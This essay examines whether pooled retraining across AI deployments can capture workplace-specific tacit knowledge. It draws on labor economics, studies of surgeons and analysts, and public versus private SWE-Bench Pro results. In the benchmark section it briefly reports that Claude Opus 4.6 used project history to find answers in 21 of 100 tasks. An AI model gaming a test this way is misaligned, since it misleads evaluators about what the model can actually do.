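# Local Tacit Knowledge and the Limits of Pooled Retraining Across AI Deployments

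## What is the argument that pooled retraining misses local knowledge?

In pooled retraining, an AI developer gathers data from copies of a model working in thousands of organizations, trains the shared model further on all of it, and gives every customer the updated version. A model could in principle learn this way from every set of books that any copy has handled, while a human accountant learns from her own clients and a little from her colleagues. The argument that pooled retraining has limits starts from local knowledge, meaning whatever a worker must know or be able to do in one organization that does not carry over to others. If skilled jobs depend heavily on local knowledge, experience from a thousand workplaces may still leave a model poorly prepared for the next one, and people will keep doing those jobs for longer than the models' general abilities would suggest.

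A software engineer in her first months at an insurance company may know the programming language and, from her last job, a good deal about insurance, but she lacks smaller details about her new workplace that are harder to look up. Her team never releases changes in the last week of a quarter, though no rule forbids it. The organization chart names a head of claims, but changes to the claims form need the agreement of a particular person in compliance. The old billing system rounds some premiums the wrong way because of an old promise to a large client, and the one colleague who knows the reason is on leave. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes a protocol for sharing know-how among colleagues with the help of AI, lists similar kinds of knowledge: the reasons behind design decisions, past failures, a team's own conventions, and unwritten rules of thumb. Where colleagues do not share these things,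 newcomers take longer to settle in and repeat old mistakes.

Old software can show how much a written record leaves out. Peter Naur's *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) describes a team extending another team's compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The newcomers had the full annotated program, written discussions of the design, and a contract for personal advice from the original team. Yet in several major cases, the extensions they proposed ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length and relied on patches that would have wrecked the design. Members of the original team saw the problems instantly and offered simple fixes. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless. These are anecdotes that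 Naur picked to support a thesis about programming, but the newcomers were motivated and had full documentation.

### What an AI copy can pick up on the job

Now suppose the insurer also gives the team a copy of an AI model. Like the engineer, the copy brings general skill, meaning competence that is useful in most organizations employing the occupation, and it may have more of this skill than she does. The skill is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. What the copy reads during a task goes into its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Models adapt to that text without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given the team's last ten bug reports will write the eleventh in the same format.

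Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist who interviews AI researchers, compares how much a model stores in its context and in its weights in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026). Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, builds up 320 kilobytes of working data for each token (a word or part of a word) in its context. Its weights hold only 0.075 bits for each token of its training data, about 35 million times less. The ratio measures storage, not learning, but it helps explain why a model can be so quick with a document in its context, and why nobody can simply let the context grow for years.

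The model also loses its context between sessions. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Longer context windows only delay this. In *Long-running Agents*, the software engineer Addy Osmani notes that even a million-token window fills up, and that performance falls well before it does. So after three months at the insurer, the engineer has three months of experience there, while the copy starts each new session with none unless someone has given it a way to retain what it learned.

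One option is retrieval, in which software searches the insurer's stored documents during a task and places what it finds in the context window. Another is agent memory, in which the AI agent saves notes from one session and reads them in later ones. In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, the Anthropic researcher Siddharth Mishra-Sharma (2026) describes using an instruction file and a progress file when he had Claude write a cosmology program over several days. He stresses that the notes should record failed approaches, because otherwise later sessions try them again. One sample entry names a numerical method that could not handle the equations and the method that replaced it.

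Unlike these two techniques, fine-tuning changes the model's weights or adds new ones. It is further training of an already trained model on a narrower body of data, such as the insurer's own code. One way to do it with less compute is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights for one customer or task, and leave the main weights as they are. Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that Thomson Reuters began this way, and that its models improved at the targeted tasks and got worse at others.

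Pooled retraining also changes the weights, but it makes the same change for all users. Cursor, a code editor, already does a narrow version of this. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and one shared model learns from which suggestions users accept, across more than 400 million requests a day by Patel's figure.

Continual learning is more ambitious than any of these, because it aims for lasting improvement from experience after deployment without loss of earlier abilities. Keeping the earlier abilities is the hard part. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a case at the manufacturer Bosch, where models that guide machine maintenance had to learn 25 product configurations over five years and keep working for the old ones. Methods built for continual learning beat both ordinary fine-tuning and separate models for each configuration, with cost-related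 indicators more than 40% lower than the alternatives. But learning 25 configurations from sensor data is a much better-defined problem than learning how an insurance company works.

### Three things that go by one name

"Local tacit knowledge" covers private records, unspoken know-how and changing facts, though people in this debate often treat it as one thing. A method that helps with one of these may not help with another.

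Private records are facts written down only inside the organization, such as a large client's contract, the bug history, and the code. A shared model lacks them because they never entered its training data. The remedy is access, most obviously through retrieval, provided that the search finds the right page and the copy has permission to read it. But access does not always bring competence. C3 AI, an enterprise software company, has its own system of data types that appears in no public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's internal coding evaluation, according to Lorica. Naur's newcomers similarly had access to the records but lacked competence.

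Michael Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (1962) begins with a cyclist who keeps her balance but cannot explain how. Similarly, a medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless until she has learned to apply it at the bedside. Someone who classifies insects needs years of practice, first under a teacher. Polanyi argues that a teacher's instructions always leave a gap, and that the pupil has to discover by her own effort what the teacher could not tell her.

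He did not claim that such knowledge can never be put into words. He said that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, but that a person who has learned these fragments still has to find the knack of combining them. For an AI system, the remedy would therefore be more like practice with correction than search, since there is no document to find. A model can get that practice by training on many examples of the work.

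The phrase "local tacit knowledge" combines two different properties. Balancing a bicycle is tacit, but it works the same way in every town. A model trained on millions of labelled photographs learns to recognize faces without anyone stating a rule, so people's inability to explain a skill does not greatly hinder pooled retraining. The difficulty arises when a skill is both unspoken and peculiar to one workplace, because few examples of it exist anywhere.

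The argument about changing facts comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that central planners lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are a machine that stands partly idle, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a shipper who makes a living from half-empty steamers. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts might command the best scientific knowledge. But a central authority could not have this local knowledge, because it receives only statistics, which lump together items that differ in place and quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. The circumstances also keep changing. Hayek therefore wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot".

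A developer that collects reports from everywhere and sends back one revised model somewhat resembles Hayek's planner. But the planner gets only totals, whereas a developer with permission could get complete records of the work, so the objection that averages leave out local detail has less force. The objection that local facts change quickly still applies in full. Which colleague is on leave, which server is down, and whether the client has renewed can all change within days, so even weekly retraining would deliver these facts too late. Instead of more training, the copy needs a live view of the insurer's systems or a person to ask.

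Real cases combine these kinds of knowledge. To deal with the billing system that rounds the wrong way, the engineer needs the old contract (a record), a sense of which of the system's other oddities are deliberate (know-how), and current information on whether the client is still a client (news).

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Much of the competence that skilled jobs call for is local.
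2. Data pooled from other workplaces do not carry that competence to the next one.
3. No cheap substitute (retrieval, saved notes, fine-tuning for one customer) supplies it either.
4. So whole jobs resist automation, even where a model does many of the separate tasks well.

Evidence on how much competence is local must come mainly from people who change employers. The more output or pay an experienced worker loses on moving to a similar job elsewhere, and the longer she takes to recover, the more of her skill was specific to her old employer. Slow starts among beginners are weaker evidence, since beginners are also still learning the trade. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on software agents inside companies, draws on management research that attributes the difficulty of moving knowledge between organizations to its place in routines, tools and social networks. This explains why local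 knowledge would be hard to move, but not how much of it there is.

In principle, a clean test of the claim about pooled data would retrain a model on the work of many firms and compare its performance before and after retraining at a firm that contributed no data. If the model improves as much there as at the contributing firms, the claim is false. The claim could also be false indirectly, because pooled data might teach a model the general skill of learning how an unfamiliar firm works. Experienced consultants have this skill, which includes finding out quickly who makes the decisions and what to leave alone.

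Testing the premise about substitutes requires comparing the same model on the same tasks within a single organization, with and without the documents, notes or extra training, and comparing those results with an established employee's. It also helps to know how performance changes with the amount of work already done in that setting. Price matters as much as performance, because a substitute that costs more than an employee's salary won't lead to automation.

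Extending the argument to whole jobs relies on the unstated assumption that employers cannot split the work. If one long-serving engineer can tell twenty copies of the AI what is peculiar to the insurer, the AI takes over most of the work even though no copy ever learns the company for itself. Whether firms can reorganize this way is a question about management as much as about AI.

Figures on business results provide little evidence for or against this argument. In a 2026 survey of 1,719 executives by the consultancy McKinsey, 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity, and 37% said that it had made any positive contribution to their organization's earnings. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) attributes the gap largely to know-how that only a few experts hold, which leaves companies guiding their models repeatedly, as if they were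 new employees. The start-up in that article sells a remedy for this problem, and poor management, caution about errors or slow accounting could also explain the gap.

### Patel's essays and the macrophage

Patel's argument about local knowledge developed in stages. In June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made the broader complaint that models do not improve with practice as employees do. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his podcast, and rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as cleaning up transcripts and choosing clips. They picked up his preferences within a session but lost them by the next, so he kept hiring people. The essay, which the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) published in full, compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner make one attempt, sending her away at the first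 mistake, and giving written notes to the next beginner, who could not learn to play this way however good the notes were. Patel had seen a milder form of the problem with a coding agent, which undid a hard-won improvement because its summary of the earlier work had left out the reason for it.

The saxophone example is a good argument against relying on written notes, but it doesn't support the case for local knowledge. Playing the saxophone takes the same skill in every city, and pooled retraining should be best at handling skills that every copy of a model needs.

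Patel (2025) makes the claim about particular workplaces explicit in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He asks why AI companies spend so much on teaching models individual skills, such as working in Excel. One defence is that it costs less to build a skill once, in training, than to have every copy learn it again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common tools like web browsers, but replies that most jobs also depend on "company and context specific skills", which AI systems have no robust and efficient way to acquire.

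Patel illustrates the argument with a dinner conversation. A biologist said she had lately been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, which is that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training procedure for each small part of their jobs. It would not be worth building one for identifying macrophages on slides prepared the way this laboratory prepares them, then another for the laboratory's next small task, and so on through the hundred judgments in a working day.

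The researcher was probably right about what a model can learn. Telling a macrophage from a lookalike is the sort of recognition Polanyi described. People learn it from examples under a teacher, and models learn from examples too. Patel's objection is about cost, so the story bears on the premise about cheap substitutes and much less on the premise about pooled data. A model trained on slides from two hundred laboratories might work well at a new one, or the slide preparation there might differ enough to cause errors, and we can't tell which from a dinner anecdote.

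Another passage in the same essay seems at first to conflict with this argument. Patel expects diminishing returns from deployment. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would find anything important that the others had missed. But if every workplace were as distinctive as the macrophage story suggests, the millionth should still be learning plenty. The two passages are consistent only if the diminishing returns apply to the shared part of the work and the local part never becomes useful to the pool.

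In a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel argues that a shared training run cannot include knowledge of how a particular organization fits together, how to work with its systems and people, and what usually goes wrong there. Training methods that change a model's weights need to see the same lesson many times, as Cursor's do through its users, and a single workplace offers too few repetitions. A person can learn from so few examples, and so can a model within its context window, but the model keeps what it learned only until the window closes. Patel does not treat this limit as permanent. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes updating one customer's version of the weights from merging many such versions back into the main model. He says merging may be the harder problem, but expects developers to manage both in time.

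Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, thinks the gap is one of degree. In his view, models are worse than people at judging their own work and at learning from few examples, but they are improving at both. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that better in-context learning and saved notes might amount to learning on the job. He added that a collective of copies could pick up most skills faster than a person, and that AI systems will speed up the research still needed.

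## How much of a skilled worker's competence is tied to one employer?

Economists call the skills and knowledge that make a worker productive human capital. Gary Becker, who did much to found the theory in the 1960s, separated general human capital, which raises a worker's output equally at many employers, from firm-specific human capital, which raises it more at her present employer than elsewhere. The engineer at the insurance company already knew her programming language when she was hired and can use it in her next job, but her knowledge of why the billing system rounds some premiums the wrong way will be worth nothing there.

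Rival employers will bid for general skill, so a firm that doesn't pay for it loses the worker. They won't bid for firm-specific skill, which is useless to them, so the worker and her firm share what it earns. She gets more than she could elsewhere but less than she is worth to the firm, and both lose if she leaves. Economists cannot observe firm-specific skill directly, but its effect on pay lets them look for it in wage records.

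### Pay and years with one employer

The usual method compares people who have the same total years of work but different lengths of time with their current employer. If the longer-serving ones earn more, the difference, called the return to tenure, might be payment for skill that is useful only there. Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, pointed out that in many studies this return is nearly as large as the return to work experience in general. Read literally, that means people lose about half of what they learn on the job when they change employers.

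Lazear, a labor economist at Stanford, doubted that firm-specific skills could matter as much as everything else a person learns at work. The stock examples of such skills are knowing where the restrooms are and whom to ask to get something done. An academic economist knows useful things about her own university, but she has learned far more economics from seminars, papers and colleagues, and she can take all of that to another university.

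Part of the apparent return to tenure may reflect who stays in a job. Good workers, and people who suit their jobs, tend to stay, so long-serving employees would earn more than newcomers even if nobody learned anything specific to their employer. Joseph Altonji and Robert Shakotko argued in 1987 that this effect had inflated much of the earlier evidence. Robert Topel accounted for it in a 1991 paper and still found a significant return to tenure.

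Even a real return to tenure needn't reflect local skill. Some employers hold back pay until later in a career as an incentive, and senior staff may be better at bargaining. The skill may also belong to the occupation or the industry. Lazear reports that Kathryn Shaw (1984) estimated the effect of experience in an occupation at about four times the effect of tenure with a firm. He also cites Derek Neal (1995) and Daniel Parent (2000), who found that the firm effect disappears after controlling for industry and occupation. *How General Is Human Capital?* (2010), by Christina Gathmann and Uta Schönberg, compares occupations by their tasks, so two with different names can call for much the same skill.

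None of this occupational skill is local, so pooled retraining could in principle supply it.

### The same skills in different proportions

Lazear explains the return to tenure with a model in which every skill is general, but each firm uses the skills in its own proportions. His example is a small Silicon Valley company that sells tax software, whose managers need to know some tax law, economics and Java programming. Many firms want each of these skills, but hardly any want all of them in the same mixture, so a manager who leaves will probably end up at a firm that uses only part of what she knows.

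With two skills, A and B, a worker's earnings at firm i are

y_i = λ_i A + (1 − λ_i) B

where λ_i is the weight, between 0 and 1, that firm i puts on skill A. Suppose a worker has 8 units of programming (A) and 2 units of insurance knowledge (B). At a software company with a weight of 0.8 on programming, she earns 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8. At an insurer with a weight of 0.3, she earns 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8. Moving from the software company to the insurer costs her 3 units, or 44% of her earnings, although both firms use both skills. The loss equals (λ₁ − λ₂)(A − B), so it grows with the distance between the firms' weights and with the lopsidedness of her skills. A colleague with 5 units of each would earn 5 at both firms.

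Workers develop a lopsided mix of skills because learning is costly and they expect to stay with their employer. In Lazear's model, a worker with probability p of staying keeps learning skill A until the cost of one more unit reaches pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ̄, where λ₁ is the weight her current employer puts on that skill and λ̄ is the average weight across firms. The more likely she is to stay, the more closely she fits her skills to that employer, and the more she loses if she has to leave.

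In Lazear's simulations, the return to tenure ranged from one tenth to nine tenths of the return to experience. The highest figure required a 90% chance of staying with the firm and an economy in which each firm uses only one of the two skills. When the weights firms place on the skills were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio was three tenths at the same chance of staying. The model can therefore reproduce the large returns to tenure in wage studies only if firms differ more in the skills they use than most real firms probably do.

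If Lazear were entirely right, local differences would matter little for a generally trained AI model. A system with 8 units of each skill would produce 8 at either firm, because A − B is zero, and pooled retraining could raise both skills for every copy at once. People specialize because they have limited time to learn, and that limit is much weaker for a model trained on everything.

The formula assumes that the worker already knows what the firm wants from her, and it leaves out anything useful at only one firm. Lazear shows how to include these things by adding a factor with a positive weight at one firm and zero weight everywhere else. His example is knowing the personalities at the firm. He considers it unrealistic to explain large returns to tenure this way, because such factors are unlikely to add up to as much as all the skills firms have in common. But he does not say they add up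 to nothing, and general training would not supply them.

Under Lazear's account, but not the traditional one, a worker who loses her job should lose less where many employers want similar workers, because she can find a firm that weights skills much as her old one did. If her skill consisted of knowing whom to ask at her old firm, having more employers nearby would not help her.

### What firms do when a worker dies

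Lazear also remarked that a death could show whether senior workers are worth more than their pay, because losing a worker hurts the firm if she had firm-specific skill and helps it if she was overpaid. Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, used about 34,000 unexpected deaths in Germany to study how easily firms can replace workers.

Jäger and Heining took the deaths from social security records for 1980 to 2007. Each worker who died was under 65, worked full-time, and had no hospital stay or long sick leave in the previous five years, which rules out most slow illnesses that an employer might have prepared for. The firms had between 3 and 30 full-time employees, small enough that the effect of losing one person would be detectable. For each death, they found a surviving worker of the same age, sex and education, with similar pay, at a firm with the same number of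 employees. Wages at the two groups of firms moved in parallel before the deaths, which supports treating the later differences as effects of the deaths.

The death raised the remaining staff's pay, which would not have happened if a firm could simply hire an equal replacement. The average full-time coworker earned €173 more in the following year, a rise of about 0.6%, and became about 0.3 percentage points more likely to stay with the firm. Over five years the extra pay for all coworkers totaled about €3,300, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. Firms hired an additional 0.40 workers in the first year, 0.22 in the second and 0.08 in the third. About a quarter of this hiring was in other occupations.

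The gains went mainly to coworkers who did similar work. Those in the same broad occupation as the deceased earned €239 more in the first year. When the deceased had worked in a highly specialized occupation, coworkers in other occupations earned €364 less, presumably because their work was worth less without the specialist.

The results also fit Lazear's prediction about the number of employers. After deaths in specialized occupations, coworkers in the same occupation gained about €440 where that occupation was locally scarce and €111 where it was common. This supports a skill-weights explanation for at least part of the effect, because scarcity outside the firm would not matter if the lost skill had been purely internal knowledge.

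Jäger and Heining then estimated what it costs to replace a worker. In their model, a firm chooses how much to pay its current staff and how many people to hire, and each additional hire in a year costs more than the one before. They chose the costs that made the model best match the changes in wages, hiring and retention. Intuitively, firms raised everyone's pay for very little extra retention, so losing people must have been expensive.

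The estimated replacement cost was €65,000 to €84,000, or 2.3 to 3 annual salaries, although the study's introduction puts it at about two. If part of the extra pay was for longer hours, the estimate drops to 1.34 salaries. A much simpler calculation, dividing the extra pay by the extra years of work it bought, gives roughly one. A later version of the study, *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024), again concluded that replacement costs are large.

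Surveys of firms' spending on recruiting, hiring and training usually put the cost at about one month's pay. Jäger and Heining think these surveys miss raises given to keep the remaining staff, the time a newcomer needs to pick up unspoken know-how, and the value of a worker who suited the job well. All three explanations are plausible, but only the second is about local knowledge. Their estimate of the loss also includes the cost of finding someone with scarce general skills, so we can't use it to work out how much of the loss came from local knowledge.

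A more direct sign would be a larger effect when the deceased worker had been at the firm longer. The estimated effects are slightly smaller for deaths of workers who had been there less than five years, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no difference.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Wages and hiring are only indirect evidence of local skill. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) measures performance directly, comparing the same heart surgeons at different Pennsylvania hospitals at about the same time. Most of these surgeons work under contract and can operate at more than one hospital, and in an average quarter about 30% of the surgeons did. The anesthesiologists, nurses and technicians who work with them are usually hospital employees.

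The data cover every coronary bypass operation in the state in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. Huckman and Pisano predicted each patient's chance of dying in the hospital from the patient's age and illnesses and the number of bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter. They counted bypasses at the same hospital separately from those elsewhere. If a surgeon's skill transferred fully between hospitals, an operation elsewhere would reduce the risk of death as much as one at the same hospital.

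Surgeons' mortality rates at a hospital fell as they did more operations there, but hardly changed with the number they did elsewhere. An increase of one standard deviation in a surgeon's cases at a hospital, about 18 operations a quarter, was associated with a drop of 0.34 percentage points in mortality there, a 19% reduction relative to the average predicted mortality of 1.8%. An increase of one standard deviation in cases elsewhere, about 10 operations, was associated with a drop of 0.01 points, which was not statistically significant. Per operation, the in-house effect was about sixteen times larger. The difference between the two effects was significant at the 3% level and remained after controlling for the earlier results of both surgeon and hospital. However, the estimate for outside operations is imprecise, and its margin of error reaches almost to the in-house figure.

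Surgeons who operate often at one hospital might get better results there because of their influence rather than their familiarity with the hospital. Bypass surgery brings in a lot of money, so a surgeon who does much of a hospital's bypass work may be able to insist on the best anesthesiologist and nurses. To test this, Huckman and Pisano added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass cases as a measure of influence. The effect of in-house volume shrank to 0.26 points but remained significant, which suggests that familiarity matters too. However, the difference between in-house and outside volume was then significant only at the 13% level. A surgeon's share depends on her number of cases, so the data cannot separate the two measures well. In the published version, *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Huckman and Pisano still described the evidence for familiarity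 as preliminary.

The practical effect is modest. Huckman and Pisano calculated that if every surgeon who worked at more than one hospital moved all her patients to her main one, about 1,400 patients a year would move and roughly 12 fewer would die, out of an average of 598 deaths a year. The estimate assumes that hospitals and surgeons do not otherwise differ in quality.

The finding that outside operations didn't help is also easy to overinterpret. The study measured only the previous quarter's work, by surgeons who had up to seven years of residency and fellowship behind them. It shows that the latest ten operations at another hospital add little at this one, but a surgeon's earlier training may still carry over between hospitals.

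Huesch (2011), in *Provider-hospital "fit" and patient outcomes*, used 12,983 bypass admissions in Massachusetts from 2002 through 2004 to estimate how much of the variation in sixteen outcomes came from hospitals, surgeons, and pairings of a surgeon with a hospital. The pairings accounted for a small but meaningful share of the variation in how the team ran the operation, which medicines patients received, and where patients went after discharge. For death or readmission, nearly all the variation came from patients and hospitals. Huesch nevertheless concluded that the pairing had its own effect on outcomes.

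Both findings can be true, because Huckman and Pisano measured how much mortality changes with volume and Huesch measured how much of the total variation a factor explains. Whether a given bypass patient dies depends mostly on how ill the patient is and on chance. In the Pennsylvania data, the standard deviation of the outcome (died or survived) is 17.3 percentage points. A shift of 0.34 points explains about 0.04% of the variation between patients, or about 1% on the log-odds scale commonly used for such outcomes. So even a factor that cuts deaths by a fifth would explain very little of the variation.

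### Analysts who change banks

Unlike surgeons who divide their time between hospitals, analysts at investment banks may leave one employer for another. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) followed star security analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares. The earlier working paper of the same title (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) used data on analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Stars who switched employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years.

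The decline was steepest for analysts who moved to firms with weaker capabilities and for those who moved alone. It lasted two years for those who moved between firms of similar capability. Analysts who moved to stronger firms, or who brought teammates with them, showed no significant decline.

Star analysts who joined stronger firms also had to learn new systems and colleagues, so their performance should have fallen too if local knowledge were the whole explanation. More likely, part of a star's performance came from her employer's resources, and better resources made up for the lost familiarity. Analysts who moved with teammates are better evidence that stars rely partly on something learned, because a group that moves together keeps its habits of working with one another and apparently much of its performance. But analysts chose their moves, and those who could bring a team or attract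 a stronger firm may have been better or still improving. The evidence from unexpected deaths in Germany avoids this problem.

Some workers can take even their local knowledge to a new employer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When ‘Stars’ Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?* mentions hair stylists, massage therapists and chefs, whose devoted customers follow them from one venue to another. A stylist's knowledge of her regulars is specific to those customers rather than to the salon, so it remains useful when they follow her.

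### Is the local part a small residual?

Huesch found that the pairing of surgeon and hospital explained a small share of the variance in deaths after heart surgery. But a share of variance is a poor measure of how much of a worker's competence is local. Every surgeon in these data had years of training, and a skill that everyone has cannot explain differences between them. Local knowledge can be missed in the same way, because if all the surgeons at a hospital know its routines equally well, the benefit counts as an advantage of the hospital and not of any pairing. The small share therefore doesn't show how badly a fully trained surgeon would do on her first day at an unfamiliar hospital.

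The share of a skilled worker's competence that is tied to one employer also appears small when estimated from wages, after controlling for occupation and industry. Wages probably understate this local skill somewhat, because the employer keeps part of what the skill earns. Seniority pay that is unrelated to output biases the estimate upward.

Replacement costs look much bigger. The workers who died had averaged about nine and a half years at their firms. Spread over that time, a cost of 1.34 to 3 annual salaries is 14% to 32% of annual pay per year of service. This crude conversion overstates the local part, since the cost also includes the search for a successor, the scarcity of general skills and raises for colleagues. The estimate also comes from small German firms, where one person may be the only one who knows how something works.

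Changes in mortality look large in relative terms because deaths are rare. A slight improvement in a team's coordination can prevent a noticeable fraction of those deaths, even if it reflects only a small part of what the surgeon knows. The same may be true of other work where mistakes are rare and serious, though nobody has measured that here.

I read the numbers as showing that most of a skilled worker's competence is general or specific to her occupation, while the smaller local part noticeably affects the quality of the work, especially in specialized jobs and close teams. This supports only a weak form of the argument's premise that much competence is local. The studies observed people, and how far AI systems fall short inside an unfamiliar organization is a separate question with its own measurements.

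Stars who moved between comparable firms took two years to catch up. At the German firms, the number of employees was back to normal in the second year after a death, but coworkers' extra pay lasted into the fourth. Jäger and Heining lean toward the explanation that new hires need more than a year to become full substitutes, but the extra pay may also have lasted because firms find it hard to take back a raise. None of the researchers tracked a newcomer's work month by month, and Huckman and Pisano could not tell whether surgeons and hospital teams had learned to work together or had suited each other from the start.

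## How much worse do AI systems do inside an organization they do not know?

Surgeons and analysts perform somewhat worse in unfamiliar workplaces. An AI model's performance could drop more than theirs because it has no colleagues to ask informally, or less because it can read far more of the organization's existing code than a new hire would.

To find out, the insurance company could have the same model attempt two hundred tasks that its engineers finished last year, twice each. On the first attempt, the model would get only the code and the task as the engineer first received it. On the second, it would also get the team's unwritten rules and the reasons behind old decisions, and it could question a long-serving engineer. The insurer's reviewers would then accept or reject each attempt without knowing whether the model had this extra help. The difference in acceptance rates would show how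 much worse the model does without local knowledge, and repeating the test with newer models would show whether the gap is shrinking. An engineer from another company could also attempt the tasks without the team's help, to show whether the gap is larger for an AI system than for any newcomer.

Published studies come close to this design without matching it. Most of them cover software, where automatic tests make success cheap to measure.

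### Public code and private code

One way to approximate the test is to run a model on public code and then on code that only one company has. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for this by researchers at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with data and tests. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 repositories (a repository is the stored code of one project, with its history of changes). The public set contains 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects, and the private set contains 276 tasks from 18 codebases that Scale AI acquired from early-stage startups. Scale AI keeps the remaining 858 tasks, which come from other open-source projects, unpublished.

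Each task starts from two consecutive versions of a project, where the later version fixed a bug or added a feature. The model gets the earlier version and a description of the change, and must write a patch, a set of edits to the code, that makes the change. It succeeds if the tests for the new behavior now pass and the tests that passed before still do. The original patches average 107 lines across about four files.

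In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and 14.9% of the private ones, according to Scale Labs' results page. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%, respectively.

Scores on both sets have since risen a great deal. Morph, which sells AI models and coding tools, copied Scale's private-set results on September 14, 2026. The best score was 51.5%, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, almost three times the best of 2025.

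In many rows of that table, the public and private scores are not directly comparable. For the original paper, Scale AI limited each attempt to $2 and 50 turns, where a turn is one step in which the model acts and sees the result. It later reran the public tasks with 250 turns and no cost limit, and GPT-5 scored 41.8%. The board still lists GPT-5's private score as 14.9%. The gap is about 27 points, but most of it probably comes from the looser limits.

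The comparison is fairer for six models. Scale AI ran the two models from 2025 under the same limits on both sets. It ran the four newer models on both sets with mini-swe-agent, a program that lets a model read files and run commands.

| Model | Public tasks solved | Private tasks solved | Fall in points | Fall as a share of the public score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025 runs) | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 | 35% |
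| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025 runs) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 22% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 27% |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 9% |

All six models did worse on private code. The margins of error for the newer models are three to four points on the public set and about six on the private set, so Claude Opus 4.6's drop could be chance. The uncertainty is probably larger than these margins, because tasks from the same project resemble each other. Scale Labs reports that on some public projects every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while on others some models solved more than half. With only 11 projects in one set and 18 in the other, the choice of projects could move the gap by several points.

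### What else differs between the two sets

A model may have read the public projects during training, including the later versions that contain the answers. Scale AI tried to prevent this by choosing projects with copyleft licenses, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the code on the same terms. These licenses should discourage AI developers from training on the projects, but developers may still do so.

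Prior exposure to public projects makes it hard to tell from the scores how much of the fall is due to missing local knowledge. If the model memorized an answer, its public score is inflated and part of the fall is an artifact. If it learned how a project's parts fit together and which conventions its maintainers follow, it has the kind of familiarity that it lacks at a startup, and the fall measures how much that familiarity helps.

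Agents could also look up some answers while they worked. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a separate run in which the testers hid each project's history of changes and blocked GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source code. Blocking GitHub matters only for the public tasks, because the startups' code isn't publicly available there. Morph cites a bug report whose writer found Claude Opus 4.6, running with mini-swe-agent, exploiting the project history in 21 of 100 tasks. Scale AI has not said which version of mini-swe-agent produced its newer scores.

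Faulty tasks are a further problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decision, flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and a team of experienced software engineers flagged 249. In one task, the instructions called for one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests required two. Other tasks had tests that enforced unstated requirements that no reader could reasonably have inferred. OpenAI withdrew its earlier advice that developers use the benchmark.

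OpenAI traces these faults to the way people wrote the original code. Maintainers and contributors worked out the details in long exchanges, but nobody updated the written description to match. This is a small example of local knowledge, since the people involved knew what they meant. However, we learn little about a model's ability to work in a company when it fails because of a second space. OpenAI's count covers only the public set, so nobody outside Scale AI can say whether the private tasks are better or worse. If faults are more common in the private tasks, part of the drop in scores on private code comes from bad tests.

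Two features of the benchmark probably make the gap look smaller than it would be on the job. First, Scale AI's staff wrote a list of requirements for each task and, where necessary, the names that new code had to use. Deng and colleagues say their scores therefore show how well a model carries out a change after receiving "significant details", rather than how well it resolves ambiguity. At the insurer, this would be like someone tracking down the colleague on leave before the AI started work. Second, early-stage startups have had little time to accumulate old promises to large clients. So the benchmark measures how models cope with unfamiliar code much more than how they cope with unfamiliar organizations.

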